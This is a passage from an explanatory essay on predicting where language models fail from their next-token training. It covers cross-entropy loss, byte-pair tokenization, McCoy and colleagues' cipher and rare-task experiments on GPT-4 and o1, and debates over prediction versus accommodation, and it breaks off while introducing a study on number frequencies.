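# Predicting Where Language Models Fail from Their Next-Token Training

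## How next-token training works, and what counts as predicting an error from it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make one mainly by having it predict, an enormous number of times, what comes next in a web page, a book or a piece of code, given the text so far. They don't write separate instructions for translation or arithmetic. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that people were surprised when this training, on enough text, produced a system that could do so many different tasks.

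Language models also make odd mistakes. Next-token training is simple and well known, so some researchers have tried to predict from it where those mistakes will occur. Testers can only ask a finite number of questions, and a theory of a model's weak points would help them choose which ones to ask. But people usually notice a mistake first and find a reason for it in the training later. To distinguish a prediction from hindsight, we need to know what the training rewards, what the model takes in, and what would count as a real prediction.

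### What the training rewards

A model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token becomes a little more probable. Researchers call this first and longest phase pretraining. The quantity it lowers is the loss, which, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, essentially means error. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss:

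$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigned to that token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if the probability was 0.5, and 4.605 nats if it was 0.01.

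Suppose that in the training text the words "my neighbour has a pet" lead to "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly 70/30 pays on average

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.611 \text{ nats.}$$

A more confident model, which predicts 90/10, pays

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.1) = 0.765 \text{ nats.}$$

The confident model has a lower loss when the word is "cat" (0.105 against 0.357) but a higher loss when it is "dog" (2.303 against 1.204), and "dog" appears often enough to make the confident model's average loss higher. Even a 50/50 prediction has a lower average loss than the confident model, at 0.693. A model that gave "dog" zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time "dog" appeared.

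The general rule is that if $q$ stands for the frequencies in the text and $p$ for the model's prediction, the average cost splits in two:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The term $H(q)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, 0.611 nats in the example, and no model's average loss can be lower. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between prediction and text, and is 0.154 nats for the 90/10 model. It is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

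The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If 30% of the sentences on some subject are wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong continuation a probability of 30%. A passage also adds to the loss each time it occurs, so a model can predict a passage that occurs twice badly with very little effect on the total, compared with one that occurs a million times. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so the model has no frequencies to copy and must generalise from similar passages, in a way that the loss alone does not determine.

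### What the model takes in

The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a 1994 data-compression technique. Translation systems at the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. The final vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol for each merge.

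Take a tiny text that contains "one" five times, "won" three times and "bone" twice, and ignore the end-of-word marker that Sennrich and colleagues add. Three merges go like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "one" | "won" | "bone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | o n e | w o n | b o n e |
| 1 | o + n | 10 | on e | w on | b on e |
| 2 | on + e | 7 | one | w on | b one |
| 3 | w + on | 3 | one | won | b one |

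BPE uses only spelling and frequency, so pronunciation does not affect how it splits words, and word structure has little effect. For example, "one" shares a token with "bone", which does not rhyme with it, but not with "won", which sounds the same. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

The model then gets each token as a number. Those three pieces become 359, 71 and 66291, and nothing in 66291 shows that the piece contains two p's. A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled or how they sound, but only indirectly, from other text that contains this information.

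### What post-training adds

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers first tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate how well the model's outputs match the desired behaviour, and further training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. For reasoning models, developers add a stage that trains the model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

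The later training stages can reward a correct answer however rare it is as text, so an argument from the cross-entropy loss applies directly only to the model as pretraining leaves it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this sort of argument into an explicit method in *Embers of Autoregression* and acknowledged this limit. They analysed only next-word prediction because it takes up much more of the training than instruction tuning does, and they conjectured that it therefore does more to shape the model. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it needs checking again for the reasoning models that came later.

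### From the training to the errors

McCoy and colleagues call their approach teleological, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. They took it from cognitive science, where the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Embers*, argues that the level of the problem suits language models especially well, because their internal procedure is obscure but people wrote down the training objective.

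McCoy and colleagues follow the psychologist John Anderson in examining a system's goal, environment and computational limits. For a language model, these are the training task (next-word prediction), the training data (Internet text) and the architecture (a type of neural network called a Transformer). The researcher asks what habits a system would pick up under those pressures, and then where the habits would do harm in a different job. They illustrate the method with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. One would expect it to have a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food, and experiments in 1989 found that it does. They also cite human back pain, which biologists trace in part to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

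This approach predicts errors from how a model was trained, so it needs no access to the model's internals or record of its past mistakes. McCoy and colleagues compare it to inspecting the factory instead of the box. They used it to develop their best-known hypothesis, that accuracy falls when the correct answer is improbable text.

Researchers disagree about how far this analysis can go. Keller and Eisenmann write that researchers fail to predict many kinds of capabilities and behaviours from the objective, the data and the architecture alone. McCoy and colleagues also expect the analysis to miss some properties, and they warn that a researcher who misjudges the goal can be misled. Biologists have long made a similar complaint about explaining every trait as an adaptation. McCoy and colleagues recommend treating each conclusion as a hypothesis and testing it.

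Critics often blame next-token prediction for errors that come from the training data or the architecture. McCoy and colleagues describe several models that kept writing about the Boat Race, the rowing contest between Oxford and Cambridge. The models had learned from a collection of Wikipedia articles that included 159 on the race, one for each year, with whole sentences repeated word for word. Next-token prediction on other text would not have produced that habit, so the data were the main cause. Architecture can also cause errors. Older recurrent networks had to compress everything they had read into a fixed-size memory, so they lost details from early in a long text whatever their training objective.

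McCoy and colleagues illustrate the effect of input format with a 1986 neural network that learned to form English past tenses from verbs coded by their sound. "Break" and "brake" were the same input, so the network could never produce "broke" for one and "braked" for the other. Today's tokenizers have roughly the reverse weakness. McCoy and colleagues treat the tokenizer as part of the architecture, but it makes sense to separate the two because developers can change the tokenizer while keeping the rest of the network design.

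The way to settle such questions is to change one component and hold the others fixed as far as possible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives this a definition. A system is sensitive at some stage if an intervention there changes its error rate:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{error, unchanged}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error, after intervention } j] \neq 0$$

The intervention might split the same word into different tokens, or keep the model's probabilities and change only the rule that picks a token from them. Boman adds that a drop in errors does not prove that the changed stage is the only cause, since the stages interact. He reports no experiments, so this is a proposal for how to identify the causes of errors. Most claims about language models have never been tested this way.

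### "Harder" and "impossible"

McCoy and colleagues insist that their claims about failure have the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", which is weaker than claiming that a language model cannot do X at all.

Comparisons and impossibility claims need different evidence. For a comparison, it is enough to test X and Y in the same way, and a plain prompt will do. An impossibility claim is true only if the model fails however it is prompted, so a fair test has to use the most favourable conditions available. McCoy and colleagues followed this rule when they tested a prediction they regarded as absolute, about a cipher based on keyboard layout. They switched from plain questions to a prompt that walked the model through the steps.

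One good counterexample refutes an impossibility claim, but a comparison is far harder to refute, perhaps too hard. McCoy and colleagues hold that any setting which shows the predicted gap supports their claim, even if the model gets both X and Y right every time in other settings. That is logically fair, but a gap that appears only under unhelpful prompts matters less and less to users. The size of the gap and which models show it also matter.

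Boman cautions that a model's failure at a task does not show that its architecture makes the task impossible, and a proof that some Transformer could do the task does not show that a trained one has learned to. These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions, such as the numerical precision or how many intermediate steps the model may write.

### Does it matter who spoke first?

A researcher might argue from how models are trained that they will fail at some task, then run the test and find that they do. A colleague might instead notice the failure first and then come up with the same argument. Philosophers of science say that the colleague has accommodated the evidence, and predictivists think that the first researcher's theory is better supported. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, illustrates this intuition with a scientist who gathers her evidence in secret, fits her theory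 to it, and then announces the result as a prediction. Most people feel that she has cheated, but if the order made no difference, she would have lied only about an incidental detail.

Arguments for predictivism go back at least to William Whewell in the nineteenth century, who thought that a theory could not get a surprising prediction right by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a modern version by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. We have no reason to believe him. Another person predicts all 99 results beforehand and gets them right. The chance of doing that by guessing is $(1/2)^{99}$, so even if we first thought it unlikely that she had a reliable method, that is now a more likely explanation than luck, and we should take her prediction for the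 hundredth toss seriously.

Other arguments are more practical. Peter Lipton pointed out that someone who has to reach a known result may fudge the theory to fit it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worry about overfitting, where a theory fits the data so closely that it also fits the noise.

When explaining a language model's errors, there is a real danger of adjusting the explanation to fit the result. One can blame the data when a model fails on something rare and the architecture when it fails on something common, but the same factors could have explained success too. Karl Popper objected to this kind of flexibility in Freud and Marx. Selection is also a problem. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant-training experiences with later personality traits, and was likely to find some strong correlations by chance. Anyone who tries enough prompts on a language model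 is similarly likely to find some errors that fit their explanation by chance.

Others have denied that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when it was predicted in advance. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions served to "impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes reasoned that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that this ground and the evidence provide all the support, regardless of when the hypothesis was proposed. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets and uses the draws to estimate the proportion of black ones. The draws support the estimate very well, although the estimate was built to fit them. Marc Lange altered the coin story so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails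 and heads. Someone who only watched the tosses can then predict the next one about as credibly as someone who predicted them all.

Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation is better evidence than prediction, because data that a theorist had to accommodate are less likely to be manipulated. The argument also applies to language models, since a researcher who has publicly forecast a failure has a motive to keep trying prompts until the failure appears.

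John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that it matters in itself whether a theory came before the evidence. He thinks it matters whether the theorist needed the evidence to fill in some adjustable part of the theory. This seems the most useful position for language models. The cross-entropy formula has no part that can be adjusted to fit a known failure, so the failure supports an explanation that really follows from the formula, even if someone proposed it afterwards. But an explanation that also needs a guess about undisclosed training data can be adjusted by changing the guess. Outsiders can rarely see how much adjusting went on, and Douglas and Magnus stress that scientists never have the perfect information that would make the order irrelevant. An early date is therefore good evidence that nobody tailored the argument to the result.

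### Five questions for each claim

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** It is an advance prediction only if a dated statement precedes the observed failure. Where a paper publishes a hypothesis and its test together, readers have to take the authors' word for the order. McCoy and colleagues say that most of their experiments started from the analysis.

2. **When did someone test it?** A long gap can mean that the test used a kind of model the original claim never had in view.

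3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The candidates are the loss, the data, the tokenizer and the architecture, and the answer affects what a developer would have to change to remove the error.

4. **What did the first test show?** This includes the size of the effect, and whether the test suited the strength of the claim.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** A failure may have gone away because models grew, because post-training targeted it, or because the model now writes out its steps. Any of these is enough to end an impossibility claim. A comparative claim about pretraining can survive all of them, though it may no longer tell users much about the models they have.

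## Lower accuracy when the right answer is improbable text

A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Anyone who knows the shift can recover the message by counting back, whether it is a cliché or nonsense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would decode nonsense less accurately than clichés.

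*Embers of Autoregression* presented this prediction in September 2023, together with the experiments that tested it. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) The cipher is one case of the paper's general hypothesis about improbable answers. The paper also predicted that models would do worse on tasks that rarely appear in the training data, and that an improbable question would matter too, but less than an improbable answer. These predictions are surprising because they cover tasks with a fixed procedure and a single right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

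### The argument from Bayes' rule

Suppose a model receives an input $x$, such as an enciphered message, and has to find the most probable output $y$. Bayes' rule says that

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so it has no effect on which one comes first. The output that maximises $P(y \mid x)$ is therefore the one that maximises

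$$P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The likelihood $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the enciphered text $x$ if $y$ were the hidden message. The prior $P(y)$ is the probability of $y$ as a piece of text, before taking the cipher into account.

Someone who has mastered rot-13 assigns a likelihood of 1 to the correct message and 0 to all the others, so they choose the correct message however small its prior. But neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. If a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages will have nonzero likelihood, and the prior will affect which one it chooses.

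Here is an invented example. A model has to decode "bjy", which is rot-13 for "owl", at the end of a sentence where "own" would be far more usual. Say the likelihood is 0.6 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own", but "own" is 20 times as common in that position. If there are no other candidates, the model gives "own" a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{2.0}{2.6} \approx 77\%$$

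The model answers "own" even though its knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" by six to one. If it knew the cipher better, and the likelihood of "own" were only 0.01, the probability of "own" would drop to 25% and the model would get the word right. So the bias towards common text should weaken as a model gets better at a task, and may not be visible in a model that is nearly perfect.

Bayes' rule holds for any probabilities, so predicting errors also requires the premise that models learn ordinary English much better than they learn ciphers. The cross-entropy loss gives good reason to expect this, since nearly every page of the training text contains ordinary English and very few contain rot-13. Relying on the prior also lowers the average training loss. For example, if a model can't distinguish whether the next word is "own" or "owl", it will have a lower average loss if it gives "own"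 the higher probability. This does harm only when the right answer is the unusual one.

McCoy and colleagues claim that a model will behave as if it calculated a prior and a likelihood separately, not that it actually does.

### What happened when the answer was improbable

McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The models had to decode shift ciphers, translate into and out of Pig Latin, reverse the order of words, form acronyms, count, sort, multiply, apply a simple formula, put misplaced articles ("the", "a") back where they belonged, encode text with a cipher based on the keyboard, and give people's birthdays. Most of these have a short procedure that works equally well on any words. The tasks also had to be hard enough for the models to make mistakes, since two perfect scores would show no gap. (Tokens hide the letters of a word, but a separate check found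 that both models could spell almost any word that is a single token.)

To vary the probability of the answer, the team took 100 sentences from the news site GlobalVoices. They used another language model to swap some of the words for unlikely ones of the same length, in both letters and tokens, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. Then they shuffled the words of the odd sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

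- Probable: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Less probable: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Improbable: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The prompts simply asked for the answer, without telling the model to work step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell on every task where the team varied the answer in this way:

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
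|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Putting articles back in place | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

In the rot-13 test, the enciphered questions were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy came from the answers. In the article task, the question and answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so either could have caused the drop, though further tests suggested it was the answer. The acronym task used single words instead of sentences, ranging from common ones like "stopped" to rare ones like "gamelin", and the gap in accuracy was much smaller. It was wider for GPT-3.5, which fell from 39% to 18%.

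The team also ran a subtler test than scrambling the word order. They took the probable sentences and changed one word in each to a similar word that was grammatical but unexpected, so that "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it". The theory predicts that when a model decodes one of these sentences wrongly, it will give the original sentence. Both models gave the original more often than the correct answer. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", changed "otters" to "others", and turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". This is the best evidence for the theory in the paper, because simply being bad at ciphers would not explain why the models' mistakes favored the more probable sentence.

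GPT-4's answers were much less accurate on less familiar shifts. With a shift of 10, its answers averaged 68.4 single-character edits from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and many were famous quotations. It decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is roughly what the formula implies. If a model has almost no information about how the cipher works, the likelihood is about the same for every message, so its answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

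Some errors don't fit as well. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 replaced "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" with "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so general frequency can't explain the error. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to the prompt, which was about ciphers and made related words more probable. That is reasonable, because a language model's probabilities always depend on context. But it makes the theory more flexible, because predicting a mistake then requires knowing what the prompt makes probable.

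The theory also led to an unexpected prediction that models would count more accurately when the right answer is a common number. The models had to count the letters or words in lists of up to 100 items. Longer lists were harder, as expected, but accuracy was more closely related to how often a number appears on the web than to its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. Both models also did better on numbers that are at least twice as common as their near neighbours than on those neighbours. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then answered 30 again when there were 29.

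### Common and rare versions of the same task

For the prediction about rare tasks, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with rare ones that looked no more complex. The models did substantially better on the common version in all seven pairs. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
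| Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Linear function | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$: 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$: 0% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many websites contain examples of it. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay". Its variants differ only in what they add to words that start with a vowel, such as "-way" or "-hay". GPT-4 was more accurate on variants that appeared more often in a large collection of web text. Boar Etruscan, a version invented for the study, adds "-uv" instead of "-ay". GPT-4 got 39% of sentences right in Pig Latin and 13% in Boar Etruscan.

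The shift ciphers gave the starkest results. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can count back one or three letters can also count back two. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers (Julius Caesar used 3), and people use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers on internet forums. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and below 3% on all the others.

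Each rare task is as simple as its common partner for a person, but it may be harder for a model that reads tokens. The second letter of a word might be harder to extract from a token than the first, in which case frequency would not account for all of the 73-point gap on acronyms. The sorting task has a better control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% accuracy for ascending order and 80% for descending. If working backwards were difficult in itself, accuracy should have dropped for descending order as well.

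The frequencies are estimates because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. McCoy and colleagues instead counted examples in public collections of web text. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in those collections, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on more explanatory writing about ciphers, and fewer forum posts, than the public collections contain. They may be right, but this explanation is a guess about undisclosed data, made to fit the result.

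### Why improbable questions matter less

The probability of the answer should affect accuracy whenever the model is uncertain about the answer, which is most of the time. The probability of the question should matter only when the model needs to have been trained on that particular input. For example, a model needs training text about a person to give their birthday, but it doesn't need to have been trained on a particular list of words to reverse it.

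McCoy and colleagues tested this by running several tasks in the opposite direction, so that the probable or improbable English was the input. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. The probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, the effects were inconsistent and mostly tiny, and in two of four cases the models did slightly better with the rarer items. As expected, GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least frequently mentioned.

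In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice in a 26-letter alphabet brings it back to the start. This allows a direct comparison of the effects of input and output probability. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly but encoded only 21%, so it did better when the output was English. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was ordinary English and 86% when the question was. The probability of the answer may not explain the whole gap in rot-13. Byte-pair encoding splits unfamiliar strings into many small tokens, so a model has to get more tokens right when it writes enciphered text.

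Later work on a different kind of task also suggests that a question's overall probability is a poor guide to errors. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict when small open models would misread idioms and metaphors. The input's average probability often did not help, but measures of how probability varied from word to word did considerably better.

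### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the effect?

All the accuracy figures so far come from plain prompts, which don't produce a model's best performance. Small changes in wording can have large effects. When McCoy and colleagues added the uninformative sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", both models became significantly better at the Celsius formula. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but 17% of the time when they were written in words with alternating capitals. The team also noticed informally that the chat version of GPT-4 was much better at reversing words than the version they had tested.

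McCoy and colleagues repeated the shift-cipher tests with chain-of-thought prompts to see whether the gaps depended on plain prompts. Decoding improved a great deal, while encoding seemed to get worse. The models still did better on common shifts and on probable sentences.

They had already used a chain-of-thought prompt for the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. They expected models to fail because models have no bodies and have never used a keyboard, and GPT-4 did score 0%. But it scored only 1% when the prompt included the keyboard layout and 12% when the prompt listed every replacement, so ignorance of keyboards can't be the whole problem. The correct answers are also gibberish, so the argument about improbable text also predicts low accuracy here, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

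In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied what goes wrong when a model does write out its steps. They gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings to decode one letter at a time, then asked for the whole word. Some answers were common words, like "mariner", and others were nonsense, like "xcbrouw". On the rot-13 cipher, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable strings right and 26% of the least probable.

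The written steps make it possible to see where the gap arises. If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model might write STAY instead. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often the steps were right and how often the final answer was right, for 100 strings of each kind. Adding up their counts gives this table:

| Shift and type of answer | Steps spell the correct string | Final answer is correct |
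|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's letter-by-letter steps were about equally accurate for words and nonsense strings. Nearly all of the gap appeared when it combined the letters into a final answer. With a shift of 4, it spelled out 21 nonsense strings correctly but then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. With probable words, the same tendency turned 34 incorrect spellings into correct answers. This is close to what the Bayesian argument describes, with the written letters as uncertain evidence and familiar words having a higher prior probability.

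GPT-4 also corrected its steps more often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised enough rot-13 to go straight from the cipher to the answer, which would give it another way to reach the answer when its steps were wrong.

GPT-4 could do the reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 32% with letters but was nearly perfect when the researchers turned the same problem into one about sequences of numbers. Writing out the steps also mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy was about as low as with no steps at all.

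However, probability was not the only influence on accuracy. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, as if GPT-4 counted in whichever direction was shorter and sometimes made mistakes along the way. This is ordinary task difficulty, which the argument about probable text does not predict. Accuracy spiked at 13, which needs the most counting but is the most common shift. Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

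### The test on o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Its extra training might have removed habits left over from next-word prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, reported in October that it had done so only in part. (Yao had joined OpenAI by then, and the paper says that he took no part in its speculation about how o1 works.)

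When four of the tests were rerun on o1, it did worse on improbable answers in all of them. On ciphers, o1 was much better than GPT-4, doing about as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most probable ones. But its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed how many tokens it contained. The number of these "thinking tokens" is a second measure of difficulty, and it can vary even when accuracy is close to 100%. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more of them when the answer was improbable.

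The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. In the acronym task, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. A test this easy could hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the five pairs of tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the decoding task, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on ordinary sentences, but better with 13 on improbable ones.

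Researchers who keep making a test harder may well find errors eventually, but harder lists alone give no reason for a model to do better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. The direction of the gap is therefore still evidence for the theory. o1's use of thinking tokens also supports the theory to some extent, since it used far more of them for the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks, though about the same number for both versions of the other three.

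McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why o1 remained less accurate when the right answer was improbable text. One is that o1 still produces its text by predicting tokens, so it is biased towards probable text, as earlier models were. The other is that the bias enters when o1 compares lines of reasoning, because a line that leads to a sensible-sounding answer may seem more likely to be correct. Outsiders could not tell which was right without seeing o1's hidden reasoning text.

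### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the recent evidence is indirect.

Some evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that shows its chain of thought. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes R1 decoding a shift cipher after a long chain in which it repeatedly questioned its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". This looks like the bias that McCoy and colleagues suspected in o1's choice between lines of reasoning, although R1 still gave the correct answer. When the researchers asked R1 to encode a message, it wrote correct steps followed by an incorrect answer, much as GPT-4 had done when decoding. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often R1 behaves this way. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, found that R1 and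 the other models whose errors it examined often got names wrong in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding text, so this also fits the theory, but other explanations are possible.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a prior directly. They gave random strings of letters to three small models, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2, and had them judge which shift had produced each string. Random letters contain no clue, so an unbiased model would treat all the shifts alike, but none of the three did. The larger Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers think may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. This confirms that models can favour some answers without any evidence. However, the experiment tested preferences among shifts, not messages,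 and did not measure how often the models decode real text correctly.

Other results suggest that reasoning can reduce a model's dependence on plausibility. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences like the one in its title, describing either plausible or implausible events. On hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude's accuracy without reasoning was 18.0% for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.8% and 60.8%, removing the small advantage of plausible sentences. For Gemini and DeepSeek, though, reasoning helped more with the plausible sentences. The experiment also varied the question, which McCoy and colleagues expected to matter less than the answer.

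As of 2026, models can still be much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of riddles correctly but only 30.1% of versions without a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller gap, with 97.8% and 91.1%.

### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** McCoy and colleagues stated it in September 2023, in the same paper as the first results. GPT-4 had been available for six months, and they had no dated plan from before the experiments, so informal use of the model may have shaped their hypotheses. They did publish results that went against them, such as the inconsistent effects in counting, which suggests that they weren't simply selecting the successes. The central argument also has little in it that anyone could adjust. It needs only Bayes' rule and the premise that models learn English better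 than ciphers.

2. **When did someone test it?** The first tests came with the claim, and the test on o1 came a year later. The o1 test is cleaner in one way, because nobody could have fitted the 2023 hypothesis to a model that didn't yet exist. The sentences and tasks had been public since 2023 too, and if OpenAI had trained o1 on them, that would more likely have narrowed the gap than widened it. But the prediction took less of a risk this time. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might weaken the effect or that next-word training might preserve it, so they could have explained either result. The o1 test is good evidence that the effect was not a quirk of GPT-4, and weaker evidence that next-word training causes it.

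3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The claim about improbable answers rests on the loss, together with data that contain far more ordinary English than cipher text. The claim about rare tasks rests mainly on the data. None of these experiments trained otherwise identical models on different data or with a different loss, so the causes remain an inference.

4. **What did the first test show?** GPT-4 lost between 9 and 81 percentage points when the answer was improbable. Plain prompts were enough to test a comparison, and the later work with chains of thought showed that the gap did not depend on them.

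5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The claim about improbable answers held for o1-preview, and the claim about rare tasks held there only on harder tests. Whether either holds for the best current models is unknown. If those models now decode simple ciphers almost perfectly, the original tests could no longer reveal a gap, and researchers would need harder ones that still have a single right answer.

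## Rare facts and altered versions of familiar tasks

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded common ciphers far better than rare ones, but they could only estimate how common each cipher was in the model's training text. Other models have public training data, so researchers have counted how often a fact or a form of a task appears in it and tested the prediction that models are more accurate on the facts and forms that appear more often.

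Common passages count for more in the total cross-entropy loss, which gives some reason to expect models to do worse on rarer cases. But a model that had learned a general procedure for multiplication would do as well with 23 as with 24, whichever number was more common. The prediction therefore also assumes that models often learn something narrower than the general procedure.

### Counting numbers and names

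Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often whole numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested three models trained on the Pile, the largest being the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, with questions of the form "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. They measured the effect of frequency by subtracting accuracy on the least common tenth of first numbers from accuracy on the most common tenth.

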